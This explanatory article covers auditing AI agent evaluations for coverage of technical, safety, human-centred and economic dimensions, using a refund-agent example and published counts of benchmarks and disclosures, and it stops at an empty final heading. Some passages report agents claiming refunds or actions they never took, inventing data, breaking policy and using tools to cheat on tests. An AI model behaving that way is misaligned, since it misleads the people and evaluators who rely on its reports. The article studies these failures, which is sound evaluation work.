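# Auditing AI agent evaluations for coverage: technical, human-centred, safety and economic measures

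## What an agent evaluation can measure, and what coverage means

An AI agent is a language model running in a loop. It plans, calls tools, reads the results and acts again until it reaches a goal or stops. Companies use agents to repair software, search records, book appointments and deal with customers. An agent evaluation tests how well the agent does such work, and sometimes also what the work costs and whom it harms. Hamin and Edelman, writing for the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, describe agent evaluations as tests of whether a model can use tools over many turns, with feedback, to solve complex problems. Auditing an evaluation for coverage means asking which properties of the agent it measures and which it leaves out. *The Measurement Imbalance in Agentic AI Evaluation Undermines Industry Productivity Claims* (Jafari Meimandi, Aránguiz-Dias and colleagues, 2025) reviewed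 84 papers and found that published evaluations focus heavily on technical metrics.

### An agent that handles refunds

Suppose an online shop wants an agent to handle refund requests. A customer writes that a kettle arrived broken. The agent confirms who the customer is, looks up the order, reads the refund policy, refunds the money and sends a confirmation. The language model does the reasoning. The software around it, called the scaffold (or, by some authors, the harness), consists of the tools for reading orders and paying refunds, the prompts, the memory of the conversation and a limit on the number of turns. The full sequence of messages, tool calls and tool responses in one attempt is called the trajectory.

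Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* sketches a test for such an agent, with several graders working on the same attempt. One checks the final state of the shop's systems to see whether the ticket was resolved and the refund went through, since an agent can announce a refund it never made. Another checks that the agent made the required tool calls, including an identity check and a refund of no more than 100. An LLM judge (a language model used as a grader) rates whether the agent showed empathy, explained the outcome and relied on the policy it had fetched. The conversation must end within ten turns, and the test logs tokens and response times.

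A benchmark is a fixed, usually public collection of such tasks with a common scoring rule, so that people can compare agents. The closest benchmark to the refund case is τ-bench, which tests agents on retail and airline customer service with a language model playing the customer. An evaluation plan is the written set of tests, metrics and studies that the shop will use to decide whether to deploy the agent. It might combine a benchmark with the shop's own past tickets, a simulated attack and a trial with real customers. Coverage is the extent to which the plan measures the dimensions that the decision depends on.

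### Why one success rate says less about an agent

When a model only answers questions, its answers are all there is to evaluate, and the share that are correct summarises its performance fairly well. *Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents* (Mohammadi, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares testing a language model to examining an engine, and testing an agent to examining the whole car under various driving conditions.

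Part of the difference is that an agent's result doesn't show how the agent reached it. An agent that pays the right customer without checking identity leaves the same database entry as one that checked. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, looked for cases like this on τ-bench. They ran GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 four times on each task and had GPT-5 judge the transcripts against the shop's or airline's policy. Between 27 and 78 per cent of the runs that the benchmark counted as successes contained a violation: the agent broke a rule, misstated the policy, claimed an action it had not taken, invented data, or ignored what the customer had asked for. The exact shares deserve some caution because GPT-5 was also one of the agents tested, although the researchers did review 131 cases by hand.

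Results also change from run to run. On the retail tasks in the same experiment, GPT-5 had a success rate of 79 per cent. It succeeded at least once in four attempts on 92 per cent of the tasks, and in all four on 58 per cent. A shop cannot tell from the success rate alone how often the agent will handle a request correctly once and fail at the same request another time.

A success rate quoted for a model is the rate for that model paired with a particular scaffold. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) compared public results on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, for 20 models that each appeared with at least three scaffolds. The median gap between a model's best and worst scaffold was 13.6 percentage points. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, scored 59.4 per cent with one scaffold and 80.2 per cent with another. These results are leaderboard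 entries rather than a controlled experiment, so prompts and budgets may differ along with the scaffold.

Finally, an agent takes actions, so its mistakes can have effects before anybody relies on what it says. For example, it can pay out a wrong refund. An early mistake can also spread through the later steps. Hamin and Edelman warn that agents can also use their tools to cheat on the test itself.

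### Nine dimensions in four families

The table sets out nine dimensions, each with the property in question and one thing that the shop might ask.

| Family | Dimension | The property | A question about the refund agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | Task completion | The agent brings about the end state that the task asks for. | Is the refund in the payment system, for the right order and amount? |
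| Technical | Trajectory quality | The steps on the way are sound, necessary and in a workable order. | Did the agent read the policy before it promised money? |
| Technical | Tool use | The agent picks the right tool and gives it the right arguments. | Did it call the refund tool with this customer's order number? |
| Technical | Reliability | Results hold up over repeated runs, changed conditions and time. | If ten customers word the same complaint differently, do all ten get the same decision? |
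| Technical | Latency | The agent replies and finishes quickly enough. | How long does the customer wait for a first reply, and for the money? |
| Technical | Running cost | Tokens, tools, retries and infrastructure stay within budget. | What does the shop pay to operate the agent, per completed refund? |
| Safety | Safety | The agent avoids harm, keeps to its permissions and resists manipulation. | Can a customer talk it into refunding a stranger's order? |
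| Human-centred | Human-centred factors | People can use the agent, understand it and trust it to the right degree. | Do staff notice when the agent proposes a wrong refund? |
| Economic | Economic value | The work is worth more than it costs after checking, correction and failures. | Does a refund now cost the shop less, all told, than before? |

Eight of the nine come from the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), which brings together health systems, AI developers and researchers. In July 2026, CHAI announced its framework for testing agents and noted that no accepted gold standard for agent evaluation exists (CHAI, 2026). One entry in CHAI's *Testing and Evaluation (T&E) Framework*, "Evaluation Dimension Coverage", is a measure of whether an evaluation protocol covers task completion, trajectory or behaviour quality, tool use, reliability, safety, human-centred factors, latency and economic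 assessment. The list is not specific to medicine, because CHAI drew it from three general works on agent evaluation, including those by Jafari Meimandi and colleagues and Mohammadi and colleagues. CHAI gives no score or pass mark for the measure, and no rule for deciding when a protocol "covers" a dimension.

The ninth dimension comes from splitting CHAI's "economic assessment" in two. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026), a survey of what agents cost and what they achieve, makes a similar distinction. The first half covers the tokens, calls and monetary cost of executing a task. The second covers whether deployment lowers the cost of the whole workflow, taking into account time saved, review, rework and net value. In an invented example, the refund agent uses 30 cents of tokens per case, and an employee paid $30 an hour spends four minutes checking each one. The check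 costs $2, nearly seven times as much as the agent, but a plan that logs only tokens would not record it.

Trajectory quality can't always be judged against a single correct workflow, because an agent that plans as it goes may have several good routes to the same refund. For such cases, CHAI's *Agentic AI*, the scope document for the framework, recommends expert review of the steps or comparison with a set of acceptable plans. Its definition of an agent excludes a chatbot that explains the refund policy but doesn't interact with any other system, and most of the nine questions would not apply to such a chatbot.

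### The same metric in different boxes

Mohammadi and colleagues divide evaluation targets differently, into behaviour, capabilities, reliability, and safety and alignment. Behaviour covers what a user perceives from outside, plus cost, while capabilities include tool use, planning and memory. Their scheme has no human-centred or economic category. User satisfaction and usability appear under behaviour, as metrics of output quality.

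Jafari Meimandi and colleagues use two classification schemes in one paper. In their literature review, they coded each work as technical, human-centred, safety and governance, or economic, and the four families in the table above follow that division. For future evaluations, they propose four axes: technical, human-centred, temporal (whether performance drifts and whether users and the system adapt) and contextual (whether the agent fits the rules, risks and economics of its setting). The second scheme has no separate categories for safety and economics, which fall largely under the contextual axis. It also moves workflow integration from human-centred to contextual.

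A few common metrics show how much the filing varies.

| Metric | Mohammadi and colleagues | Jafari Meimandi and colleagues, review categories | CHAI | Nine-dimension list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response time | Behaviour | Technical | Usefulness, usability and efficacy | Latency |
| Choice of the right tool | Capabilities | Technical | Safety and reliability | Tool use |
| Cost of running the agent | Behaviour | Technical | Both usefulness and business | Running cost |
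| User satisfaction | Behaviour | Human-centred | Usefulness, usability and efficacy | Human-centred factors |

Levinson and Feldman (2026), in *From Performance to Purpose*, use another scheme, which divides the evaluation of language models into performance, interaction, operations and governance. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models, Agentic AI* (2026) has a separate category for oversight, with metrics such as how often an agent halts cleanly when someone tells it to stop. That metric belongs under safety in the nine-dimension list.

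The choice among these divisions affects an audit, though none of them is the correct one. CHAI lists first-attempt task completion under "safety and reliability", next to its metrics for policy violations. A refund plan that measured only completed refunds could therefore be counted as covering "safety and reliability", even if nobody had tried to trick the agent or counted its forbidden actions. CHAI's own coverage measure avoids this problem by listing task completion, reliability and safety separately. Fairness is one of the four principles by which CHAI sorts its metrics, but the coverage measure does not name it. An auditor can place it under safety, as Jafari Meimandi and colleagues did with fairness audits, provided that this is written into the plan before anyone starts rating.

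### Rating coverage from 0 to 2

A yes-or-no tick also hides the difference between a test that depends on a property and a test that measures it. Mazaheri and Mazaheri (2026), in *AgentAtlas*, offer a three-step scale, which they applied to fifteen agent benchmarks:

- **0, absent:** the benchmark does not directly test or report the property. SWE-bench Verified, which asks agents to fix real bugs and runs software tests on the result, gets 0 for security.
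- **1, partial:** the tasks exercise the property, but the benchmark does not isolate or score it. OSWorld, a benchmark of work on a desktop computer, gets 1 for trajectory quality. Its tasks take many steps, but its main reported figure is task success.
- **2, strong:** the benchmark scores or annotates the property directly. τ-bench gets 2 for tool use.

For borderline cases, they ask whether a benchmark measures a property separately or merely exercises it. The distinction matters because nearly every agent task exercises nearly every technical property. For example, any completed refund involves some tool calls and takes some time, so a lenient auditor could count a single success rate as covering six dimensions.

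It is safer to reuse the scale for evaluation plans than to reuse the individual ratings. Mazaheri and Mazaheri rated six properties (control decisions, trajectory, tool use, security, memory and efficiency) but not human-centred factors or economic value. They made the ratings themselves, and no independent annotators confirmed them. The lists of fifteen benchmarks in their text and table also differ in three places.

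On this scale, Anthropic's refund test gets a 2 for tool use and a 2 for task completion, since a grader inspects the refund itself. It gets a 1 for safety. The identity check and the refund limit make careful conduct part of the task, but no customer tries to defraud the shop, and the test doesn't count unsafe actions. It gets a 0 for economic value, and also for reliability if the shop runs it only once. A full plan would contain several such tests, so the auditor would need a rule for combining their ratings.

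### Coverage, validity and performance

A rating of 2 means that somebody measures the dimension, but the measurement can easily lack validity, meaning that the score does not support the conclusion people draw from it. The LLM judge in the refund test scores empathy, and a reviewer could count that as human-centred evaluation. Jafari Meimandi and colleagues counted such cases in their review and flagged them as "simulated human". But no customer took part in the refund test, and the score may be a poor guide to how an annoyed person with a broken kettle would feel.

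Task completion has the same weakness, though it looks firmer. τ-bench measures it directly, yet Cao and colleagues found violations in a large share of the successes. An evaluation can also mark a good result as a failure. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task as written because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the user a better result. Auditors do not yet have a settled standard for these cases. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a call for comments on draft guidance that closed in March 2026, the US standards institute NIST observed that consistent practices for validity were only beginning to emerge.

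Performance is how well the agent scores, which is separate from coverage. Suppose one shop stages 100 attempted frauds and its agent pays out on 40 of them, while a second shop stages none and records no fraud. The first shop has strong coverage of safety, but it should not deploy its agent. The second has a coverage rating of 0 and does not know whether its agent would also have paid out on 40.

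## How unevenly the dimensions are measured

Several research groups have counted which properties agent evaluations measure. Some examined research papers, while others examined benchmarks, commercial products or the reports that developers publish with new models. Task scores are much more common than most other measures, though the size of the gap depends a good deal on what the researchers accepted as a measurement. For human-centred factors and economic value, there is effectively only one count.

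### A review of 84 papers

Jafari Meimandi and colleagues looked at all four families, so their count is the broadest. They searched the preprint server arXiv and Google Scholar with combinations of terms such as "AI agents", "LLM agents", "evaluation" and "benchmark". Academic papers and industry white papers qualified if they were in English, appeared between January 2023 and April 2025, dealt with agents or other systems based on language models, and proposed or applied a way to evaluate them. Two reviewers independently screened 138 papers and agreed on 85 per cent of them. A third reviewer decided the rest, leaving 84 papers.

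The reviewers then answered a checklist of yes-or-no questions for each paper, with three questions for each of the four categories. They had developed the categories partly by testing them on 25 papers.

| Family | What the three questions ask about | Share of papers with at least one yes |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | Performance on a task or benchmark; computing or response-time efficiency; comparison with other models or baselines | 83% |
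| Safety and governance | Safety, failure rates or edge cases; compliance or alignment frameworks; bias, fairness or ethical harms | 53% |
| Human-centred | Users, or stand-ins for them, in the evaluation; trust, satisfaction, collaboration or user behaviour; ease of use, ease of learning or mental effort | 30% |
| Economic | Business impact, return on investment or operational efficiency; performance indicators from deployment or simulation; scalability or long-term cost | 30% |

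Only 15 per cent of the papers used both a technical and a human-centred measure, and 5 per cent followed the agent or its users over time.

The measures also differed in how well established they were. Of the technical metrics, 72 per cent referred to a formal benchmark. Only 18 per cent of the human-centred metrics and 12 per cent of the economic ones used a validated instrument, such as NASA-TLX, a standard questionnaire on how demanding people find a task. About 25 of the 84 papers reviewed (30 per cent) included human-centred metrics. If the 18 per cent applies to papers, only four or five of them measured people's experience with a validated instrument.

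### How little a "yes" requires

A paper counted in a category if the answer to any of that category's questions was yes, and some of the questions are easy to satisfy. For example, a hypothetical paper about the refund agent could count in all four categories. It would count as technical if it reported the share of refunds completed. It would count as economic if it reported that the agent handles a case faster than staff do, because the codebook lists time savings under economic impact. A breakdown of the failed refunds by type would count as safety, because the codebook includes failure rate analysis there. The paper would count as human-centred if it used a language model to estimate how satisfied each customer would have been.

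The reviewers would have coded this paper as covering all four families, although it involved no customers, no attempted fraud and no calculation of what a refund costs the shop. They flagged measures that simulate human experience but still counted them in the 30 per cent for human-centred evaluation. They did not count users' unstructured impressions unless a paper backed them with a coded instrument or a quantifiable outcome.

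A yes in this review could mean a 1 or a 2 on the 0-to-2 scale for rating coverage. This leniency applies to all four families of measures, but it probably inflates technical coverage least, because most technical metrics came from formal benchmarks. The share of papers that studied real users or calculated an agent's economic value must be lower than the share counted as covering the human-centred or economic family.

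### Percentages that do not fit together

Jafari Meimandi and colleagues also give separate figures for academic and industry publications, and here there is a problem with the arithmetic.

| Family | Academic papers | Industry publications | All papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | 96% | 87% | 83% |
| Human-centred | 34% | 57% | 30% |
| Economic | 14% | 39% | 30% |

If a sample consists of two groups, the share for the whole sample must lie between the shares for the two groups. The economic figures meet this condition and would fit a sample of about 30 academic and 54 industry publications. The technical and human-centred figures do not, because the overall share is lower than the share in either group. With the same split, the group figures would give overall shares of about 90 per cent for technical and 49 per cent for human-centred measures.

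The reported 15 per cent for papers with both kinds of measure is also inconsistent with the paper's other figures. Among the academic papers, 96 per cent had a technical measure and 34 per cent had a human-centred one. These add up to 130 per cent, so at least 30 per cent of the academic papers must have had both. By the same reasoning, at least 44 per cent of the industry publications did. The combined figure must therefore be at least 30 per cent, twice what the paper reports.

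The researchers do not explain the mismatch in the second version of their paper, so the following explanations are only guesses. There might be a third group of publications that they assigned to neither side. They might also have used different totals. The caption of a chart in the appendix gives the sample as 138, the number of papers screened, while the main text bases the overall percentages on the papers that qualified.

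Despite these problems, technical measures still lead human-centred and economic ones in both groups and overall. The smallest gap between technical and human-centred measures is 30 percentage points, among industry publications. The exact percentages are less reliable, so anyone who cites the review should not rely on the 15 per cent figure, and should give the human-centred share as a range, from 30 to 57 per cent depending on the figure used. The upper end matters because it means that most of the industry publications had some kind of human-centred measure. The review gives no group percentages for safety or longitudinal studies, so nobody can check the 53 and 5 per cent figures in the same way. Jafari Meimandi and colleagues also caution that companies keep many evaluations private, and that the sample may not represent what industry does.

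### Running cost and efficiency

The review classes token use and response time as "technical", so its 83 per cent figure doesn't show how often anyone measures them. Counts of benchmarks are better evidence of that.

Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements*, asked whether existing benchmarks could guide a public authority that is considering agents. They searched arXiv and the proceedings of major machine-learning conferences for the keywords "LLM", "Benchmark" and "Agent", and found about 1,300 papers (1,304 in one passage and 1,312 in another). The language model gpt-oss-120b labelled the papers on several criteria, including whether the tasks were realistic, whether the benchmark reported cost and whether it reported fairness. The researchers labelled 54 papers by hand and rewrote the model's instructions until its labels were acceptably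 close to their own.

Cost appeared in 20.7 per cent of the papers and fairness in 1.9 per cent, while 77.6 per cent reported neither. One paper reported both. The percentages may refer to fewer than 1,304 papers, because the model also checked whether each paper presented a benchmark and tested an agent. The model's cost labels matched the hand labels perfectly, but only a few of the hand-labelled papers reported cost.

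Cost in this count means running cost (the price per token multiplied by the number of tokens a task uses), not economic value. The 20.7 per cent therefore does not estimate the same thing as the 30 per cent for economic measures in the review of 84 papers.

Mazaheri and Mazaheri apply a stricter standard, rating coverage from 0 to 2 as absent, partial or strong. The following counts are based on the ratings in their table of fifteen benchmarks.

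| Property | Strong (2) | Partial (1) | Absent (0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | 9 | 6 | 0 |
| Security | 4 | 4 | 7 |
| Trajectory | 3 | 11 | 1 |
| Control decisions (when to act, ask, refuse, stop, confirm or recover) | 2 | 12 | 1 |
| Memory and state | 1 | 10 | 4 |
| Efficiency (steps, cost and latency) | 0 | 6 | 9 |

No benchmark scored 2 for efficiency. Some have time limits or report cost as a secondary result, but the raters judged that none makes efficiency a main score across its tasks. This is reasonably consistent with the other count, in which about a fifth of benchmark papers give some figure for cost. That figure rarely seems to affect how an agent ranks.

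The zero for efficiency depends on which benchmarks are in the table. Mazaheri and Mazaheri list OSWorld-Human among their fifteen benchmarks in the text but do not score it. OSWorld-Human is designed to measure efficiency, and it applies a stricter test to OSWorld's desktop tasks by considering how many steps an agent takes. In the figures they quote, a score of 42.5 per cent under ordinary scoring fell to 17.4 per cent under the strict measure. If they had rated OSWorld-Human, the number of benchmarks with strong coverage of efficiency might well have been 1 instead of 0. Selection affects the other rows too. Three benchmarks built to annotate trajectories and three built around attacks on an agent's tools account for all the 2s for trajectory and most of the 2s for security.

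None of the counts isolates reliability. Rystrøm and colleagues considered adding robustness as a metric, but found in preliminary work that papers define it in too many different ways.

### Safety, permissions and fairness

Safety looks fairly well covered in the review of 84 papers, at 53 per cent, but much less so in counts of more specific topics. Much of the difference arises because the review's "safety and governance" category includes explanations, error recovery and regulatory compliance as well as resistance to attack. Mazaheri and Mazaheri looked only at security, and found it absent from seven of their fifteen benchmarks, including OSWorld.

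The narrowest count comes from Naik, Poudel and colleagues (2026), in *AgentStripes*, a proposal for grading how well released agents are engineered. In October 2026 they ran 600 searches and collected 1,659 records of work on agents and related topics. They sorted these mainly with a program that looked for keywords in titles and abstracts. Of the 103 benchmarks in the collection, they flagged:

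- 8 for authorisation, which concerns whether the agent has permission for what it does;
- 11 for consequential actions, such as paying out money;
- 3 for memory security, which concerns whether an attacker can tamper with what the agent stores for later use.

Authorisation and consequential actions matter a great deal for the refund agent, because it decides who gets money and then sends it. By this count, roughly one benchmark in ten deals with either property.

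But keywords are a crude way to find out what a benchmark tests. If a benchmark requires the agent to check a customer's identity before every refund, but its title and abstract contain none of the keywords for authorisation, this method would probably miss it. A keyword in an abstract can also refer to something the benchmark doesn't score. Naik and colleagues state that their counts describe their own collection and not the literature, and that several branches of the search were still producing a good deal of new work when they stopped. The counts are best taken as a sign that few benchmarks are presented as tests of permission or of consequential actions.

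Fairness is measured even less often, at 1.9 per cent in the count by Rystrøm and colleagues. One benchmark they counted, MAPS, reports how agents perform in 11 languages, so readers can see which speakers get worse service. Most of the papers that measure fairness focus on it or on related safety questions, and only two include a fairness measure in a benchmark about something else.

That last detail affects how to read all the benchmark counts. An evaluation plan can combine several benchmarks, so a dimension that few benchmarks measure may still be easy to cover. For example, nine specialised benchmarks could each measure a different one of the nine dimensions. Each dimension would then appear in only 11 per cent of benchmarks, but a plan that used all nine benchmarks would cover every dimension. However, the tasks in specialised benchmarks may have little to do with the job in question.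 The shop cannot learn from a gap between languages on a general test whether a customer who writes in Polish is less likely to get a refund for the same broken kettle. It would have to compare refund decisions across languages itself.

### What developers disclose about their products

Buyers of AI agents usually depend on what the developer has published. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) records what developers had published about 30 agent products, chosen from 95 candidates, as of 31 December 2025. To qualify, a product had to work with limited supervision, plan over several steps, act on its environment and handle a range of tasks. It also had to be publicly available, easy to set up, and either widely used or made by a prominent or highly valued developer. Twelve of the products are chat applications with tools, five work mainly through a browser or other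 on-screen interface, and thirteen are platforms on which businesses build agents for their own workflows.

The researchers filled in 45 fields for each product from public documents and, in a few cases, correspondence with the developer. A second person reviewed every entry. The researchers ran no tests of their own, and the companies commented substantively on only four of the 30 entries.

They found no public information for 135 of the 240 entries on safety, evaluation and impact. This total is a little hard to interpret, because there are eight such fields per product and they differ in kind. One of them lists known incidents, and a blank there is not a missing test. Another is for results on capability benchmarks, which belong to the technical family. The figures for individual fields are more informative:

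- The developers of 9 of the 30 products report results on capability benchmarks.
- For 25 of the 30, the developer discloses no internal safety results.
- For 23 of the 30, there is no information about testing by a third party.
- Four have a system card (a published report on a system's tests and risks) for the agent itself: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use.

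Technical results are again more common than safety results, but only by nine products to five. A buyer would find neither kind of result for most of the 30 products. The imbalance is different in the research literature, where nearly every paper has a technical measure.

The small number of agent-specific system cards matters because a safety report on the underlying model does not cover the tools and permissions added to it. Nearly all the products run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, and many of the companies selling them did not develop the model. The business platforms had the most gaps, with 66 per cent of the safety entries blank, against 44 per cent for chat applications. Their developers tend to treat safety as a matter of data security and compliance certificates. HubSpot, for example, reports that an outside firm ran a penetration test (a staged attempt to break in) on its Breeze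 agents, but Staufer and colleagues found no published method or results. An auditor who saw only the announcement could not tell whether the test covered the agents' decisions or just the servers they run on.

A blank entry means that the researchers found no public information. The developer may have run the tests and kept the results private, and a large customer may be able to get them by asking. The index also has no field for user studies, consistency over repeated runs or whether a product saves its users money. It records subscription prices and some interface features, such as measures against over-reliance, which are useful background but not evidence of how people fare with the product.

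### First-party and third-party evaluation

If developers publish little, outsiders might fill the gap. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) examines how far they do so for foundation models, the general-purpose models on which agents run. Its evidence is only indirectly about agents, but it shows which gaps an outside tester can close.

One study scored 186 first-party reports, which developers published when they released a model, and 248 sources that appeared after release, most of them by third parties. It covered seven social impacts: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance across groups, environmental cost, privacy, financial cost, and the labour of people who prepare data and moderate content. A source scored 0 for no evaluation, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for concrete results with little explanation of the method, and 3 for enough detail to understand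 the evaluation properly. The scores measure how much a source discloses, not whether the evaluation was sound.

Among the release reports, sensitive content was the best-covered dimension, but half the reports had nothing on it. The proportion with nothing was 54 per cent for financial cost, 65 per cent for unequal performance, 67 per cent for bias, 83 per cent for privacy and 92 per cent for labour. The figure for financial cost reflects some generous scoring, since a report could score 1 just by naming the hardware or running time from which a reader might estimate the cost of training.

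First-party evaluations scored 0.77 on average, and third-party evaluations scored 2.64. Part of this gap is real, but the two groups were selected differently. A developer's release report got a 0 for every impact it left out. Reuel and colleagues found the third-party sources by searching for work on these impacts and accepted only peer-reviewed papers from that search, so these sources could hardly score 0 on the topic they were selected for. The third-party average shows that outsiders who evaluate an impact usually explain what they did, but it doesn't show that they evaluate most models.

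No third-party evaluations covered labour. An outsider can test a model for bias by using it, but can't observe what a contractor paid its moderators. For agents, third-party testing is similarly more likely to help with safety than with economic value. An independent laboratory could stage frauds against the refund agent, but it could find out how many minutes the shop's employees spend correcting the agent's mistakes only if the shop kept a record and shared it.

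Coverage can also shrink. The average score for environmental cost fell from 2.25 for models released in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 for those released in the third quarter of 2025. The 2022 figure is based on only four models, but Reuel and colleagues also found declines between successive models from the same developer. Meta's early reports, for instance, included detailed evaluations of bias, while its most recent one mentioned bias only vaguely. An auditor should therefore check a supplier's documentation for each new model.

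### Where the counts agree

The best-supported conclusion is that evaluations often measure task success and tool use but rarely measure running cost and efficiency, which are also technical. Two counts with very different methods support this. It differs somewhat from the usual conclusion that technical measures crowd out everything else. Fairness is also rare in two counts, one of agent benchmarks and one of model reports. Safety figures vary so much between counts that it makes little sense to quote one without the definition behind it.

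There is much less evidence about the human-centred and economic families. Only Jafari Meimandi and colleagues counted them for agents, and their human-centred percentages conflict. It is still likely that few evaluations involve real users or estimate the agent's economic value, because papers could easily be counted in either category and seldom used a validated instrument. No second team has confirmed this yet. The three benchmark counts are also not fully independent, since they draw on overlapping literature.

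| Count | Sample and method | Technical | Safety | Human-centred | Economic value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jafari Meimandi and colleagues | 84 papers; reviewers with a yes-or-no checklist | 83% overall, 87–96% by group | 53% | 30% overall, 34–57% by group | 30% overall, 14–39% by group |
| Rystrøm and colleagues | About 1,300 benchmark papers; labels from a language model | Running cost: 20.7% | Fairness: 1.9% | – | – |
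| Mazaheri and Mazaheri | 15 benchmarks; the authors' own ratings from 0 to 2 | Strong for tool use: 9; trajectory: 3; efficiency: 0 | Strong for security: 4 | – | – |
| Naik and colleagues | 103 benchmarks; keyword flags | – | Authorisation: 8; consequential actions: 11; memory security: 3 | – | – |
| Staufer and colleagues | 30 products; public information | Capability benchmarks: 9 | Internal safety results: 5; agent-specific system card: 4 | – | – |
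| Reuel and colleagues | 186 release reports on models; detail scored from 0 to 3 | – | Any mention of bias: 33%; unequal performance: 35%; privacy: 17% | – | – |
| Agreement | | Task scores and tool use are common; cost and efficiency are not | Fairness is rare; other figures vary with the definition | One count only | One count only |

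## Why technical metrics dominate, and when that is a fault

Two of the teams that counted metrics offer explanations for their findings, but neither team tested its own. Jafari Meimandi and colleagues suggest that their figures may reflect a preference for metrics that people can automate, repeat and put on a leaderboard. Rystrøm and colleagues hypothesise that benchmark designers follow "paths of least resistance", the conventions of computer science and the available data. Other research supports parts of these explanations, but much of it comes from interviews and surveys whose participants were mainly product teams, model developers and safety researchers rather than builders of agent benchmarks.

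### Automatic scoring and the single number

Automatic scoring costs little. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports 21,730 agent runs on nine benchmarks for about $40,000 in computing, or just under $2 a run. *EarlyEval* (2026) puts one pass through SWE-bench Verified at several hundred dollars. The cost adds up for a team that tests dozens of versions, but the team can repeat the test after every change without recruiting anyone.

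Automatic scoring works only if a program can check the result. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, interviewed 20 teams with agents in production or pilot use and surveyed practitioners about 86 such systems. They found that coding agents are a rare case in which results can be checked quickly, using compilers and software tests. Mistakes by an AI agent working in insurance may become apparent only when the insurer loses money or a patient's approval arrives late.

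But the cost of measurement can't be the whole explanation. A program can log tokens and seconds for almost nothing, yet only about a fifth of agent benchmark papers report running cost. Leaderboards may be part of the reason, since a ranking needs one number to sort by. To rank agents on both accuracy and running cost, someone has to decide how much extra accuracy is worth an extra dollar.

Some evidence from outside agent benchmarks suggests that single numbers appeal to people. *Results-Actionability Gap* (van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 19 practitioners. One, a data scientist, said her team used the F1 score, which combines two kinds of accuracy, because it was "the easiest way to have one number" for colleagues who did not need to know what it meant. A researcher interviewed for *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) complained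 of an "obsession with a single metric".

Van der Maden and colleagues summarise an older survey of people who evaluate text-generation systems, and its results are mixed. Of the respondents, 54 per cent believed in using as many metrics as possible, which does not suggest a fixation on one number. But 77 per cent evaluated mainly to report results in academic papers, which is not very surprising because most respondents were academics. It remains conjecture that leaderboards lead agent researchers to leave out human or economic measures.

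### Studies with people take longer

Bo and colleagues surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics about research with human participants. The main barriers to doing it were a lack of time, funding and access to participants. Bo and colleagues recruited most of their sample through a conference on safe and ethical AI, so people who build agent benchmarks may answer differently, though they are unlikely to find it easier to recruit participants.

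Some figures come from uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without AI. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 experts about 16 such studies, which had a median of 110 participants. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) estimates that ethics review, the experiment and its interpretation could take weeks to months. The developer may update the model in the meantime, so early and late participants use different systems.

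Suppose the shop pays 110 people $30 each to try its refund agent. This costs $3,300, several times the cost of running a typical benchmark once, but still affordable. Repeating the study is the problem, because testing ten versions with new participants each time would cost $33,000 and the shop would have to wait for ten studies.

Researchers often get around this by using very few people, or none. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) includes a randomised study of whether agents help people reproduce published research, but all five participants were co-authors of the paper. *HAS-Bench* (2026) tests how humans and agents work together, but in its main experiments GPT-4.1 plays the human and is also the default judge. *How can we best evaluate agentic AI?* (Tabassi, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts at a 2025 workshop considered current simulations poor proxies for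 real people.

Money would not remove every barrier. Bo and colleagues also found that technical researchers tend to value human research less than researchers in other fields do, and to collaborate less across disciplines. The practical obstacles are real, but nobody has shown how much of the imbalance they explain.

### What companies know and do not publish

Another proposed cause is that benchmark writers do not deploy the agents, so they have no customers to survey and no wage bill to compare with the agent's cost. The evidence for this is indirect. Companies that deploy agents evaluate them differently. Fifteen of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed used no benchmark set and relied on user feedback, monitoring and A/B tests, which compare two versions on live users. In the survey, 74 per cent of the 31 people who answered the question on evaluation methods used human checks.

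In most of the checks behind that 74 per cent, an expert, operator or user confirms that the agent's output is correct. A shop employee who approves each refund, for example, is measuring task completion. The check doesn't show whether the employee trusts the agent too much or finds the work exhausting, so comparing the 74 per cent with the 30 per cent of papers with human-centred measures would be a mistake.

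Deployers' economic evidence is also patchy, even though 80 per cent of them cited higher productivity as a reason for building an agent. Only 39 per cent compared the agent with existing software or with people doing the work, and 26 per cent said no meaningful baseline existed.

Companies keep some results private. Three of the 16 studies covered in the interviews by Paskov and colleagues will probably never be published, for proprietary or security reasons. Only one person from industry agreed to be interviewed, despite repeated requests. Two of the ten model developer representatives interviewed by Reuel and colleagues described other motives. One said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". The other thought that companies say nothing about their environmental impact because they don't want to look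 bad.

### Are there too few instruments?

In the review of 84 papers, most technical metrics referred to a formal benchmark, but few human-centred or economic ones used a validated instrument. Jafari Meimandi and colleagues see a need for more instruments. But their percentages measure how often researchers used such instruments, not whether any were available. The NASA-TLX questionnaire and TrAAIT, a questionnaire on how far clinicians trust an AI system, were both available. Habit may therefore explain the low figures just as well as a shortage of instruments does.

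Reuel and colleagues conclude that developers report little on privacy and on the labour behind their data partly because reliable methods do not exist. Environmental impact is different, because developers used to report it and then largely stopped. An auditor who finds a gap in a supplier's evidence should ask whether a reliable method exists, because if one does, the supplier can fill the gap fairly quickly.

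### Four objections to measuring more

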